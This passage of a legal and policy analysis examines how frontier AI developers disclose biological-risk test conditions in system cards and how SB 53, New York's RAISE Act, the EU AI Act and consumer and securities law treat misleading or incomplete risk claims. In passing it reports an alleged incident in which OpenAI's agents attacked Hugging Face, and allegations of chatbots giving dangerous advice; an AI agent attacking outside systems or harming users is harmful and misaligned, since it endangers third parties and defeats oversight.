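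Even a helpful-only version is an imperfect stand-in for the released model with its refusals removed. Anthropic found that its helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dangerous tasks, but doesn't think this significantly affected its conclusions. It also found flaws in the model's scientific reasoning, such as overconfident plans and figures that turned out to be guesses, and acknowledged that these flaws might be worse in the helpful-only version than in the final model.

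The caveat that red-teaming participants used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 deserves more prominence. Anthropic's main reasons for concluding that the model doesn't cross CB-2 include poor technical calibration, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take expertise to catch. If some of these weaknesses were worse in the earlier version, the red-teaming results could understate how much the final model would help an expert team. Anthropic calls the earlier version "representative" and saw some of the same flaws in the final one, so the effect may be small. Readers can raise this question only because Anthropic disclosed which version the participants used.

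### How the verdicts treat the conditions

In the executive summary of its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" make a known biological weapon, but that it doesn't functionally replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic says it is somewhat uncertain about this judgement and is releasing the model with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

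This statement is far better than "no meaningful help with biological weapons". It specifies who receives the help, makes clear that the help is real and distinguishes known weapons from novel ones. But it doesn't mention the helpful-only version or the search tools. Lack of space is a weak reason for leaving them out, because the same executive summary specifies that a "helpful-only variant" produced the result of a test on influence campaigns.

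Anthropic also states its verdict more strongly in the card's executive summary than in the body. In the summary, it judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". In the fuller discussion, it finds this difficult to say with full confidence and treats the model as having them as a precaution. After the automated tests, it concludes only that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold.

Anthropic had set a level at which it would consider each of those automated results notable, which makes the results easier to judge. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, both above the level of 0.80. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions that include images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. On a third test, about DNA screening, it met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten, well short of the level for even low concern. Anthropic plans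 to drop this test because it doubts that the scores show much about whether a design would work in reality.

CB-2 has no comparably simple pass mark. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 doesn't cross it, but wanted to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". That is hard to work out from the results Mowshowitz quotes. Most participants thought they couldn't have finished their tasks in 16 hours without the model, which suggests it is powerful, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which suggests its help was inadequate. Even with the full test conditions, a reader can't tell how Anthropic weighed these findings.

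*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the September verdict, recommends that Anthropic develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run more tests with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. These proposals concern the quality of the evidence, and they would be much harder to make if Anthropic had published only the verdict.

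Anthropic also judges the model's capability separately from its risk. It believes its protections make the catastrophic risk from CB-1 misuse "low, but still not negligible". That conclusion assumes that the filters work, the vetting is effective and the weights are secure, and Anthropic lists these protections immediately before it. Quoting only the word "low" would leave out these assumptions, which matter most because Anthropic judges the underlying model capable of giving dangerous help.

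OpenAI's *Safety Overview* describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is one of the company's most prominent claims about the model, and it concerns behaviour across all kinds of harm. OpenAI explains that the evidence comes from challenging requests made by real users and from people trying to provoke bad answers, but it doesn't state how skilled those people were. The claim also depends on the model's trained behaviour staying in place, so it offers no reassurance about stolen or fine-tuned weights. OpenAI doesn't claim otherwise, but readers could take "safer" more broadly than the tests support.

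The table compares Anthropic's September disclosures on biology with the rules that could require them. The Code column covers the confidential Model Report, and the SB 53 column covers the public transparency report.

| Fact | In the system card | In its executive summary | Required by the Code? | Required by SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of attacker | Yes, one for each threshold | Basic technical background only | Probably | Only if the framework commits to it |
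| Attacker's money and time | Only "well-resourced", for CB-2 | No | Probably not | No |
| Tools in the human-run tests | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Use of a helpful-only version | Yes, though not score by score | Not for biology | Yes | No |
| Test scores | Yes | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Safeguards on the released model | Yes | In general terms | Yes | Probably, in summary |

Most of the facts that the Code requires for the confidential report therefore appear in a document that anyone can download.

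### The same test in two reports

Anthropic and xAI both use the Virology Capabilities Test, which appears in the biology and chemistry part of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. The two companies' scores are comparable only if they ran the test in similar ways.

Anthropic's own figures show how much the comparison can depend on the test's set-up. Anthropic recently updated its version of the test to support newer models' thinking settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, while Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic reasonably considers these differences too small to matter. But if the set-up can reverse a ranking within one company, a gap of a few points between two companies means very little. If only one company counted refusals as wrong answers, the gap could be much larger.

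SpaceXAI also weighs refusals differently from a company that blocks almost all biology queries at launch. In a post on Grok's biological abilities, SpaceXAI argued that a model which refuses routine biological work hampers doctors, researchers and people watching for outbreaks. It rated this risk "as equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use". The position is defensible, and many biologists would welcome it. But any verdict that the company's safeguards are adequate depends on it, because a developer that gives over-refusal this much weight will accept filters that miss more harmful requests. The AI Office could ask about this trade-off, because signatories must justify the risk they accept. In California, a general statement in the framework might be enough.

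### What the frameworks promise

The frameworks matter because a large developer in California must follow its own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety policies in December 2025, including Meta, which didn't sign the Code. All the policies METR studied in its first comparison, in 2024, used capability thresholds. A company's thresholds are therefore the most likely place to find what kind of attacker it assumes, even if it sends no Model Report to the AI Office.

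The system card shows that Anthropic's thresholds specify attackers. The thresholds appear in two documents. The Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary policy under which Anthropic commits to test its models regularly against catastrophic risk thresholds and publish its findings. The Frontier Compliance Framework was written to meet legal duties. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, it could argue that SB 53 binds it only to the compliance framework. The opposing argument is that the statute defines a framework by its function, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the voluntary policy also fits that definition. This dispute matters little for the two biology thresholds, because Anthropic states that they apply under both documents.

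Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the voluntary policy, including the reworded threshold for novel weapons and a revised approach to redactions. SB 53 requires a public justification for material changes to a framework, but Anthropic might not owe one if it changed only the voluntary policy.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines a critical capability level as one at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". Google sets each level by analysing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and working out the minimum abilities a model would need. A statement that a model hasn't reached such a level therefore applies to the model without its safeguards, even if the statement doesn't mention them.

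Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework keeps separate capability levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse and has a section on disclosures. If Google relied only on tests with its filters on to decide that a model fell below one of these levels, it would arguably be departing from its framework. This gives readers in California an indirect protection that the statute doesn't provide. The protection lasts only as long as Google keeps its current definition of the levels, which it can change if it publishes its reasons.

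xAI's promises are harder to hold it to. In the December 2025 version of its framework, it undertook to "characterize our understanding of different risk scenarios and the relevant behaviors". A one-line scenario would arguably satisfy that. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, the company notes that it is difficult to anticipate and model everything the public might do with its models. That is true, but neither California nor the EU asks for a complete list. A developer can name the two or three attackers it tested against without pretending that there are no others.

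The xAI system card for Grok 4.20 says that xAI assessed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks "in accordance with" the framework, and that it will give the method and results for each risk. This wording would make it hard for xAI to argue later that the assessment fell outside SB 53's duty to summarise.

### Compliance labels and published summaries

Anthropic describes its Frontier Compliance Framework as its compliance framework for regimes including SB 53 and the Code. It does not say this about the system card, but the card's opening pages closely match California's list of basic items. They state that the model is multilingual and produces only text, link to the usage policy, and explain how to contact the company. They also identify the Irish subsidiary that provides Anthropic's models in the European Economic Area. These details do not help a reader assess biological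 risk, but they are the items that SB 53 specifies most precisely.

California also requires a large developer to summarise how far outside evaluators took part. Anthropic reports that it ran most of its evaluations itself, and that external testers worked with versions that had harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. The statute doesn't require developers to disclose which version external testers received, but this matters because a tester who saw only a version with harmlessness training could not confirm a claim about the underlying model.

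Google's title, "Safety & Security Report", resembles "Safety and Security Model Report", the Code's full name for a Model Report. The similar title doesn't show that Google sent the same text to the AI Office or published it under the Code's rule on public summaries. That rule doesn't prescribe a title, so a signatory could publish its summary as a system card, model card or safety report. The public can't easily tell whether a publication is a required summary or a voluntary one unless the developer labels it.

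Developers could promise in their frameworks to label and publish such summaries, but METR's template doesn't encourage this. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) provides for publishing summaries of Model Reports "as necessary", the same condition the Code uses. A company that wanted to bind itself could replace "as necessary" with "for every new model". If it put that promise in the framework it publishes under SB 53, California could enforce it, even for a summary that the Code might not have required the company to publish.

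## Is a risk claim unlawful if it leaves its assumptions out?

Leaving assumptions out of a risk claim can make it unlawful. Both state laws forbid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a true statement can mislead because of what it omits. Neither law expressly requires developers to state their assumptions, but a developer that presents its lowest score as though it were all the evidence may still break the law. A developer that gives no verdict on risk is mostly safe from the ban on misleading statements, though it may breach its reporting duties.

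### What the two states forbid

Section 22757.12(e) of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) prohibits all frontier developers, large or small, from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such a statement about how they implement or comply with their frameworks. Both prohibitions exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Section 1421(4) of the RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's text, is almost identical.

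The prohibitions apply wherever the developer makes the statement, so they would cover the sample claim of "no meaningful help with biological weapons" in a system card, a launch post or an interview with the chief executive. Their subject matter is narrower, because "catastrophic risk" has its statutory definition, which probably excludes a misleading claim about how little a model helps human hackers.

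*New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) originally barred large developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" in or about the documents it required. The 2026 amendments dropped both "knowingly" and "omissions". As a result, the state no longer has to prove that a developer knew its statement was misleading, but developers can argue that the legislature chose not to punish omissions.

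That argument has some force, but the legislature replaced the whole article with a text modelled on California's, so it may have dropped the word only because it dropped the rest of the old text. A statement that misleads because of what it leaves out is still misleading. New York probably gave up only liability for omissions that don't make any statement misleading.

### Silence and half-truths

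US securities law distinguishes silence from half-truths. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) concerned a company whose subsidiary stored No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains about 3% sulphur. In 2016, the UN's shipping agency adopted a 0.5% sulphur limit for shipping fuel. Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018, it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil was declining, and its share price fell by about 41%.

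Moab, an investor, sued, arguing that a disclosure regulation had required Macquarie to report the trend and that failing to do so breached Rule 10b-5(b), a federal rule against misleading investors. The Court unanimously held that the rule covers lies and half-truths but not "pure omissions", in which a speaker says nothing and the circumstances give the silence no particular meaning. Justice Sotomayor compared a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who tells a half-truth by saying he had dessert. A duty to disclose doesn't turn silence into a misleading statement, although the regulator can still punish a breach of that duty.

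The state AI laws have a similar structure. One set of provisions determines what a transparency report must contain, and another forbids misleading statements. If a court followed *Macquarie*, a missing summary would breach the first set but not necessarily the second.

*Macquarie* is only an analogy, though. Rule 10b-5(b) expressly forbids omitting a material fact needed to keep a statement from misleading, whereas SB 53 has no such wording. California's courts will interpret SB 53, and a ruling on a federal securities rule doesn't bind them. Investors suing under Rule 10b-5 must also prove intent or recklessness. SB 53 doesn't require that, but its exception protects honest developers. Finally, the Supreme Court declined to decide when a statement is misleading as a half-truth. *Macquarie* therefore suggests that the state prohibitions don't cover complete silence, but it doesn't establish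 which partial accounts they cover.

### Three versions of the sample claim

The developer in the invented example has two scores: 8% for novices using the filtered app and 41% for biologists using a helpful-only version.

If a developer publishes no verdict on biological weapons, this is a pure omission, because there is no statement to mislead anyone. A large developer that assessed this risk under its framework would still breach its duty to summarise the assessment, but a smaller developer would have no such duty. An omission can also imply something in context. If a report lists every threshold that the model reached and biology isn't among them, readers will conclude that the model stayed below the biology threshold.

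In the second version, the developer writes only that the model "gives no meaningful help with biological weapons". Because the claim is unqualified, a reader would naturally take it to cover any attacker the developer had reason to worry about. If the developer privately thought the biologists' 41% was meaningful help, the claim is false. Otherwise the dispute is over whether the help was "meaningful", which is a judgement.

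*Omnicare* (2015), which *Macquarie* cites, is more useful on judgements. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead investors if it omits facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from it. For example, a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful might mislead investors if it never consulted a lawyer. Leaving out one junior lawyer's doubts wouldn't be enough to make the statement misleading, since people expect an opinion to involve weighing conflicting evidence. The 41% result is much more significant than one lawyer's doubts, because it is one of only two results the developer has and the only one from a test without filters.

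The third version is "The model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons: testers completed only 8% of our tasks." This sentence contains more information than the second version but is the clearest half-truth of the three. By offering a figure as evidence, the developer implies that the figure fairly represents what it found. The opinion in *Macquarie* repeats a standard example from contract law, in which a seller discloses two possible new roads near a property but not a third that might cut through it. The 41% result is like the undisclosed third road. The state could show that the sentence gave a false picture of the evidence without proving how much help is "meaningful".

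The developer could make the third version much safer legally, without publishing the higher score, by limiting the claim to what people without laboratory training can do through the filtered app. The prohibition therefore gives developers a reason to state their assumptions, because a claim with stated limits is harder to call misleading. It gives them much less reason to reveal unfavourable results outside those limits.

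The four-sentence summary that might satisfy both states' reporting duties is harder to decide. It mentions both groups of testers and reports that the model did not reach the developer's threshold. If that threshold concerns only novices, the summary wrongly suggests that the developer also judged the biologists' score against it. Readers could learn from the framework that the threshold covers only novices, which helps the developer's case, but a court might not expect ordinary readers to check a second document to understand the first.

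### What "materially" adds

Neither statute defines "materially". In securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A court could adapt this test by asking whether the missing fact would have changed a reasonable reader's view of the catastrophic risk. SB 53's findings describe the reports as a source of accurate information for "the government and the public". That suggests a court shouldn't assume that the reader is a specialist who would know to ask which version of the model the developer tested.

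The word excludes trivial errors, such as reporting 8% when the true figure was 9%. Whether a larger omission matters may depend on the baseline, which is how well biologists did without the model. If they did almost as well without it, the omission would hardly matter. If they completed only 12% of the tasks without it, the model more than tripled their score, and readers would have good reason to want to know that. A developer that never measured the baseline would struggle to show that its omission was harmless.

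The developer's best argument on materiality is that nobody outside the company can use the helpful-only version, so the 41% result doesn't describe a risk to the public. This argument is fairly strong if outsiders have repeatedly failed to get past the filters and the weights are well protected. But if a reliable jailbreak is already circulating, the helpful-only result may be a better guide to the public risk than the 8% result.

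### How good faith could answer the charge

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 had no good-faith exception. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the exception among the changes legislators had made by September. It protects a statement only if the developer made it honestly and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless developer isn't protected.

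The exception matters most for honest mistakes. Suppose a developer says that its model runs behind biological filters, unaware that the filters skip one group of users. The exception should protect the developer if it had made sensible checks, but probably not if its engineers had reported the gap a month earlier.

A developer that omitted the 41% result could argue that it considered the novice test the right one for a public product, that its published threshold concerned novices, and that outside reviewers had agreed with its verdict. It could add that SB 53 only encourages developers to match best practice in their disclosures. These points would do more to defend a narrow claim about novices than a sweeping claim about biological weapons.

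The developer might also say it withheld the higher score to avoid attracting thieves. Even if that worry was sincere, both states would have let it redact the score and explain the redaction in general terms. Because it could have told readers that something was missing, it would struggle to show that it was reasonable to present the 8% as its whole evidence.

The developer's own files may settle the question. A message from a safety researcher warning that the sentence would give the wrong impression would badly damage a claim of good faith. A record that reviewers considered the 41% and explained why it didn't change the verdict would support one. The statutes don't specify who has the burden of proof, but courts often place it on the party relying on an exception.

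### Claims about following the framework

The second prohibition, on statements about a large developer's framework, may be easier to apply because the statements can be checked against the framework's text. Suppose a framework requires tests with safeguards both on and off, but the developer runs only the test with safeguards on and then announces that it followed its framework. The announcement is false regardless of how "meaningful help" is defined.

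Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 requires little of developers. Johnston said they need only adopt a safety plan of their choice, follow it, and be honest about it. Johnston was alleging that OpenAI had broken the law, which OpenAI disputed. This summary omits the statute's transparency report and incident reporting requirements, but it correctly shows that much depends on developers being honest about a document they write themselves.

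A vague framework weakens this prohibition too, because a developer that promised only "appropriate testing" could run the novice test alone and say it had complied.

### Commentary so far

No court appears to have interpreted SB 53's prohibition, and New York's is not yet in force. Law-firm summaries have mostly restated the text. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) describes both prohibitions and notes the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. Davis Polk's summary likewise largely restates the New York prohibition on statements about frameworks.

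The LessWrong forum discussion *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* warns that the prohibition gives AI companies an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, because any statement might turn out to be misleading. *The Supreme Court's Macquarie Infrastructure Decision*, by the law firm Labaton, raises a similar concern about securities law, saying the ruling could encourage companies to stay silent on troubling topics.

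The concern is plausible for interviews and blog posts, which developers can decline to give or write. It is weaker for a large developer's transparency report, which must summarise the results of its risk assessments, though the summary may be vague. "Our model remained below the relevant threshold" contains fewer facts that could prove misleading than a page of scores, even though the page would be far more useful. The good-faith exception somewhat reduces the danger of vagueness, since a developer that carefully explains its tests has better evidence of honesty than one that writes a single sentence.

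### Consumer-protection law

General laws against deception could apply to the same omission. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices. Under the Commission's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it involves a representation or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choice about a product. Someone choosing a homework app may not care how trained biologists performed with a version of the model that isn't for sale. A hospital or laboratory-supply company might, particularly if the developer advertised safety as a reason to choose its product.

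California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* says that the law's ban on deceiving consumers applies to AI developers, and that the law makes a violation of any other state, federal or local law "independently actionable". A misleading risk claim might therefore be challenged both as deception and as a breach of SB 53, subject to the limits on who can sue under each statute.

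In November 2026, California sued OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. According to the complaint, OpenAI put safeguards on its released models but deliberately omitted or removed them while training and experimenting with others.

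These are allegations, and the case concerns an actual attack as well as how risk was described. But the alleged deception closely resembles a risk claim that doesn't say whether safeguards are in place. A company's statement that it protects its models may be accurate for the products on sale but misleading about the more dangerous versions in its laboratory. If a court accepts the theory, developers will have a reason to specify which models their assurances cover, even where SB 53 doesn't require it.

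Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's own deceptive-practices law on 1 June 2026. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) summarises the allegation that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings. AP (2026) reports that Florida also accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. Consumer law applies more naturally to harm to customers than to a hypothetical attack with a stolen model. The suit is therefore evidence that states will challenge broad claims of safety, but weaker evidence that a court would require developers to disclose the conditions of a biological test.

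Section 1424 of New York's RAISE Act preserves duties under other laws, so a developer that complies with the Act could still face a claim under the state's general ban on deceptive business practices.

### When a developer sells shares

Securities law applies more directly once a developer offers shares to the public, as Anthropic has filed to do. A company going public must file a registration statement describing its business, finances and risks. Section 11 of the Securities Act creates liability if that document, when it takes effect, contains an untrue statement of material fact or omits a material fact that the rules require or that is needed to keep its other statements from misleading. The Supreme Court noted in *Macquarie* that Section 11, unlike Rule 10b-5(b), reaches pure omissions, which means a company may be liable for saying nothing, as JD Supra also notes.

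No securities rule specifically requires a company to publish the conditions of its biological tests, but the rules do require it to describe the material factors that make an investment risky. For an AI developer, these could include the risk that a government will force it to withdraw a model, or that victims of an attack will sue. The developer would have to report the 41% result only if it mattered enough to those risks, and the test would be the result's importance to investors, not to public safety.

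The wording of the risk factor also matters. In a 2021 case about Alphabet, the federal appeals court that covers California let investors pursue a claim that the company had described security failures as a risk that might arise when it had already discovered one. By the same reasoning, a developer might mislead investors if it wrote that future models "could" help skilled people make weapons when its current model had already done so in tests. The developer could defend that wording if the result was only a laboratory finding and no harm had followed. Still, its securities lawyers would have good reason to compare the registration statement with the risk report.

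Securities law could improve risk reports indirectly. If a company tells investors that its safeguards are essential to controlling a biological risk, it will find it harder to tell the public that the model poses no meaningful risk without mentioning the safeguards. The effect is limited to companies that sell securities and to facts that investors would consider important.

### Misleading the European Commission

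Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information. "Incomplete" covers some omissions that would be pure silence under *Macquarie*. A developer asked for all its biological test results that sent only the 8% figure could face a fine even if it made no claim about what the figure meant.

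But whether an answer is complete depends on the request. If the Commission asked only for tests of the released app, the request might not cover the helpful-only result. An official who wants to know the assumptions should therefore ask for the type of attacker, the access conditions and the safeguard status of every test, including tests the developer considered irrelevant.

It is less clear whether the same ground applies to a Model Report that a signatory sends without a formal request. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request or for supplying misleading information. Read alone, the second part could cover any information given to the Commission. But Article 91 requires each request to warn of these fines, which suggests that the second part covers only answers to requests. The Commission could avoid the argument by formally requesting the same information. It could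 also rely on Article 101's separate ground for breaches of the Act itself, though breaching the voluntary Code would not automatically breach the Act.

Article 101 protects the Commission's access to accurate information, not the public's. A developer could give officials both scores, and so not mislead them, while publishing only "no meaningful help with biological weapons". A consumer in Europe would have to rely on other law, such as the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, which forbids misleading omissions likely to affect a consumer's decision to buy. As with the American rules on consumer deception, a biological test on an unreleased version of the model may be too remote from that decision to count.

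## Who can enforce these duties, and has anyone done so?

The European Commission enforces the EU duties, and the attorneys general of California and New York enforce the state ones. None of them appears to have penalised a developer for what a risk report left out. The Commission has sent requests for information, and California has sued OpenAI, though mainly under older, general laws. New York can't act under the RAISE Act until 1 January 2027.

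The Commission has by far the strongest powers. It can demand test results, run its own tests on a model and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The state laws set maximum penalties of $1 million to $3 million per violation, and an attorney general has to sue to obtain them.

### What the Commission can do

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and the AI Office carries out this enforcement. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commission could not request information, demand access to a model or recall one before 2 August 2026.

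Suppose a Model Report describes only novice attackers, and an official suspects, from the report itself or from outside information, that the model would help trained biologists much more. Companies that build products on the model can complain to the AI Office under Article 89, and a scientific panel of independent experts can formally alert it to a specific risk under Article 90. The Commission can then request documents and other information under Article 91.

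If the answers aren't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. The office can appoint independent experts and require access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It could run the biologist test that the developer never ran. Neither state law gives officials a comparable power, so they depend on the developer's choice of tests. Article 92 doesn't mention helpful-only versions, but evaluating a model's underlying abilities would make little sense if the developer could insist on leaving the refusals on.

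Article 93 lets the Commission order a developer to comply with the documentation duties in Article 53, but it doesn't mention the risk duties in Article 55 in the same way. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or to reduce a systemic risk, though it can order risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". If the problem is a missing assumption, it is therefore easier for the Commission to order the developer to complete the technical file, which must describe how the developer tested the model and the results.

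Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaches the Act, ignores an ordered measure, fails to answer a request properly, or refuses to give evaluators access to a model, even if that model is safe.

So far the Commission has used the mildest of these powers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, but these were not accusations. The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer of a general-purpose model since then. It would have had to move very fast to do so, because it must first send its preliminary findings to the developer and hear the response.

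The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, does not seem to have weakened these powers. It is best known for proposing to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. As proposed, the package did not change Articles 91 to 93 or the maximum fine in Article 101, and it would have had the AI Office also supervise systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. Enforcement for general-purpose models began on the original date.

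### What signing the Code changes

Since only a breach of the Act can lead to a fine, signing the Code mainly affects what the Commission checks. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said it would focus on whether signatories were following the Code, and that other developers might receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Article 101 also requires it to take Code commitments into account when setting a fine. That should help a signatory that made an honest mistake, but one that ignored its commitments could expect little credit for them.

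The Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign any chapter, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, were not on the list either.

xAI left out the chapters on transparency and copyright. For risk reports, this partial signature makes little difference, since the Safety and Security chapter contains the Model Report and the duty to keep records of evaluations. The AI Office can expect the same account of attackers, access and safeguards from xAI as from OpenAI.

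Meta's refusal to sign the Code of Practice probably delays the disclosure of its assumptions more than it prevents it. The Commission would need to know those assumptions to judge whether Meta's own method of compliance is adequate, and it can request them under Article 91 of the AI Act.

### Penalties in California and New York

Only the California Attorney General may sue for penalties under section 22757.15 of SB 53. A large frontier developer may have to pay up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a prohibited misleading statement, fails to report a critical safety incident or breaks its own framework.

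The section sets no penalty for smaller developers, although some duties, including the ban on misleading statements, apply to them too. A start-up with $400 million in revenue could knowingly make a false claim that its model is harmless and face no penalty under SB 53 itself.

California might use its Unfair Competition Law against smaller developers, which SB 53's penalties don't cover. That law allows court orders and civil penalties for breaches of other statutes, whatever the size of the business. SB 53 preserves duties and remedies under other laws, and its rule that only the Attorney General may sue applies to "a civil penalty described in this section". A start-up would argue that legislators deliberately spared small companies and that the state shouldn't use another law to pursue them. That argument seems stronger against a penalty than against an order to correct a false statement.

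Section 1427 of New York's RAISE Act, in the State Senate's text, penalizes the same four failings, again only by large developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Under the same section, the Act gives private parties no right to sue. The state's Attorney General can also use an older law, section 63(12) of the Executive Law, to seek court orders and restitution against a business that repeatedly acts illegally or fraudulently.

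Section 1428 sets separate sanctions for registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the regulator's costs. If it fails to file or gives false information, DIGIT, the new office in the Department of Financial Services, can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing, without going to court. Alston Privacy notes that this gives the department direct authority over AI developers outside the financial sector.

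Section 1428 requires the disclosure statement to contain "all the information required by the office". DIGIT might try to use that phrase to ask how a developer tests its models. The rulemaking power in section 1429 would be a safer basis for asking, because the rest of section 1428 concerns who the developer is, not how dangerous its models are.

### What the maximum fines mean for a large company

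Suppose a developer has $20 billion in annual revenue.

| Penalty | Maximum | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act fine | $600 million | 3% |
| One violation of SB 53 | $1 million | 0.005% |
| First violation of the RAISE Act | $1 million | 0.005% |
| Each subsequent violation of the RAISE Act | $3 million | 0.015% |
| Not registering in New York for a year | $365,000, plus unpaid costs | About 0.002% |

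The company earns $1 million, California's maximum penalty for one violation, in about 26 minutes, and $600 million, the EU figure, in about 11 days. California would have to prove 600 violations and impose the maximum for each to match that amount.

A small developer with EUR 50 million in turnover could owe the EU up to EUR 15 million, or 30% of its turnover, because the fixed cap applies whenever it is higher than the cap based on turnover. The same developer would owe nothing under California's or New York's penalty clauses. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to fine a small firm the full amount for an incomplete answer.

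Even with a low maximum penalty, the state duties might persuade a developer to add "we tested biologists with the filters off" to a report, because adding it costs almost nothing. The penalty is a much weaker reason to run a test that the developer would rather skip. If an extra biological test delayed a launch and cost this company only 1% of a week's revenue, it would lose about $3.8 million, nearly four times California's maximum for one violation.

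### What counts as one violation

Neither state law defines a violation, and the total penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. For example, if a large developer published a transparency report with no summary of its biological tests, and made the same misleading claim in the report, a launch post and an interview, a court would have to decide how many violations it had committed.

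The statutes penalise failure to publish "a compliant document", which suggests that the faulty report is one violation no matter how many summaries it lacks. Each misleading statement could be a further violation, although the developer would argue that the same sentence appearing three times is only one. If the court counted the report and all three statements as separate violations, the maximum penalty in California would be $4 million.

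In New York, the maximum penalty for four violations could be $10 million, with $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others. That total assumes that a "subsequent" violation is any later one. The developer would argue that the higher rate applies only after a court has already found a violation, which would reduce the maximum to $4 million, and the Act supports either reading.

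A state might also try to penalize each day that a faulty report stayed online. New York's legislature set a daily penalty for failing to register but not for a faulty risk report, so a court there would probably reject this. California's law has no daily penalties.

Under the Unfair Competition Law, the number of violations can be much higher. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)*, a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted violations by the number of people who received the misrepresentations. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations could bring a penalty of $1 million. If a court found that a misleading safety claim had reached a million customers, the theoretical maximum would be $2.5 billion. But judges can set far lower amounts, and a published safety report isn't much like a salesman's visit, since many customers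 will never read it.

### How regulators could learn what a report omits

A large penalty does little good if nobody notices the omission. An official can see that a report gives no score, but if the report never mentions a test involving biologists, the official can't tell that one took place. The people who ran the test are the most likely to know about it.

Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, which SB 53 added, forbids frontier developers of any size to punish certain employees for reporting, or stop them from reporting, a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. It protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, but doesn't mention journalists. The employee needs only "reasonable cause" to believe the information shows such a breach or danger.

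In the invented example, a researcher who knew about the biologists' 41% could tell the Attorney General that the company had published only the novices' 8% as evidence of safety. If the company then dismissed the researcher, the researcher would have to show that telling the Attorney General probably contributed to the dismissal. The company would then have to meet the demanding standard of "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway for legitimate reasons. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees. Because employees can sue the company themselves, this is one of the few parts of SB 53 that doesn't depend on the Attorney General for enforcement.

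Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone who uses it gets monthly updates on any investigation. The company's officers and directors see the reports and responses every quarter, except those that accuse them personally. This makes it harder for executives to claim that nobody told them a published statement was misleading.

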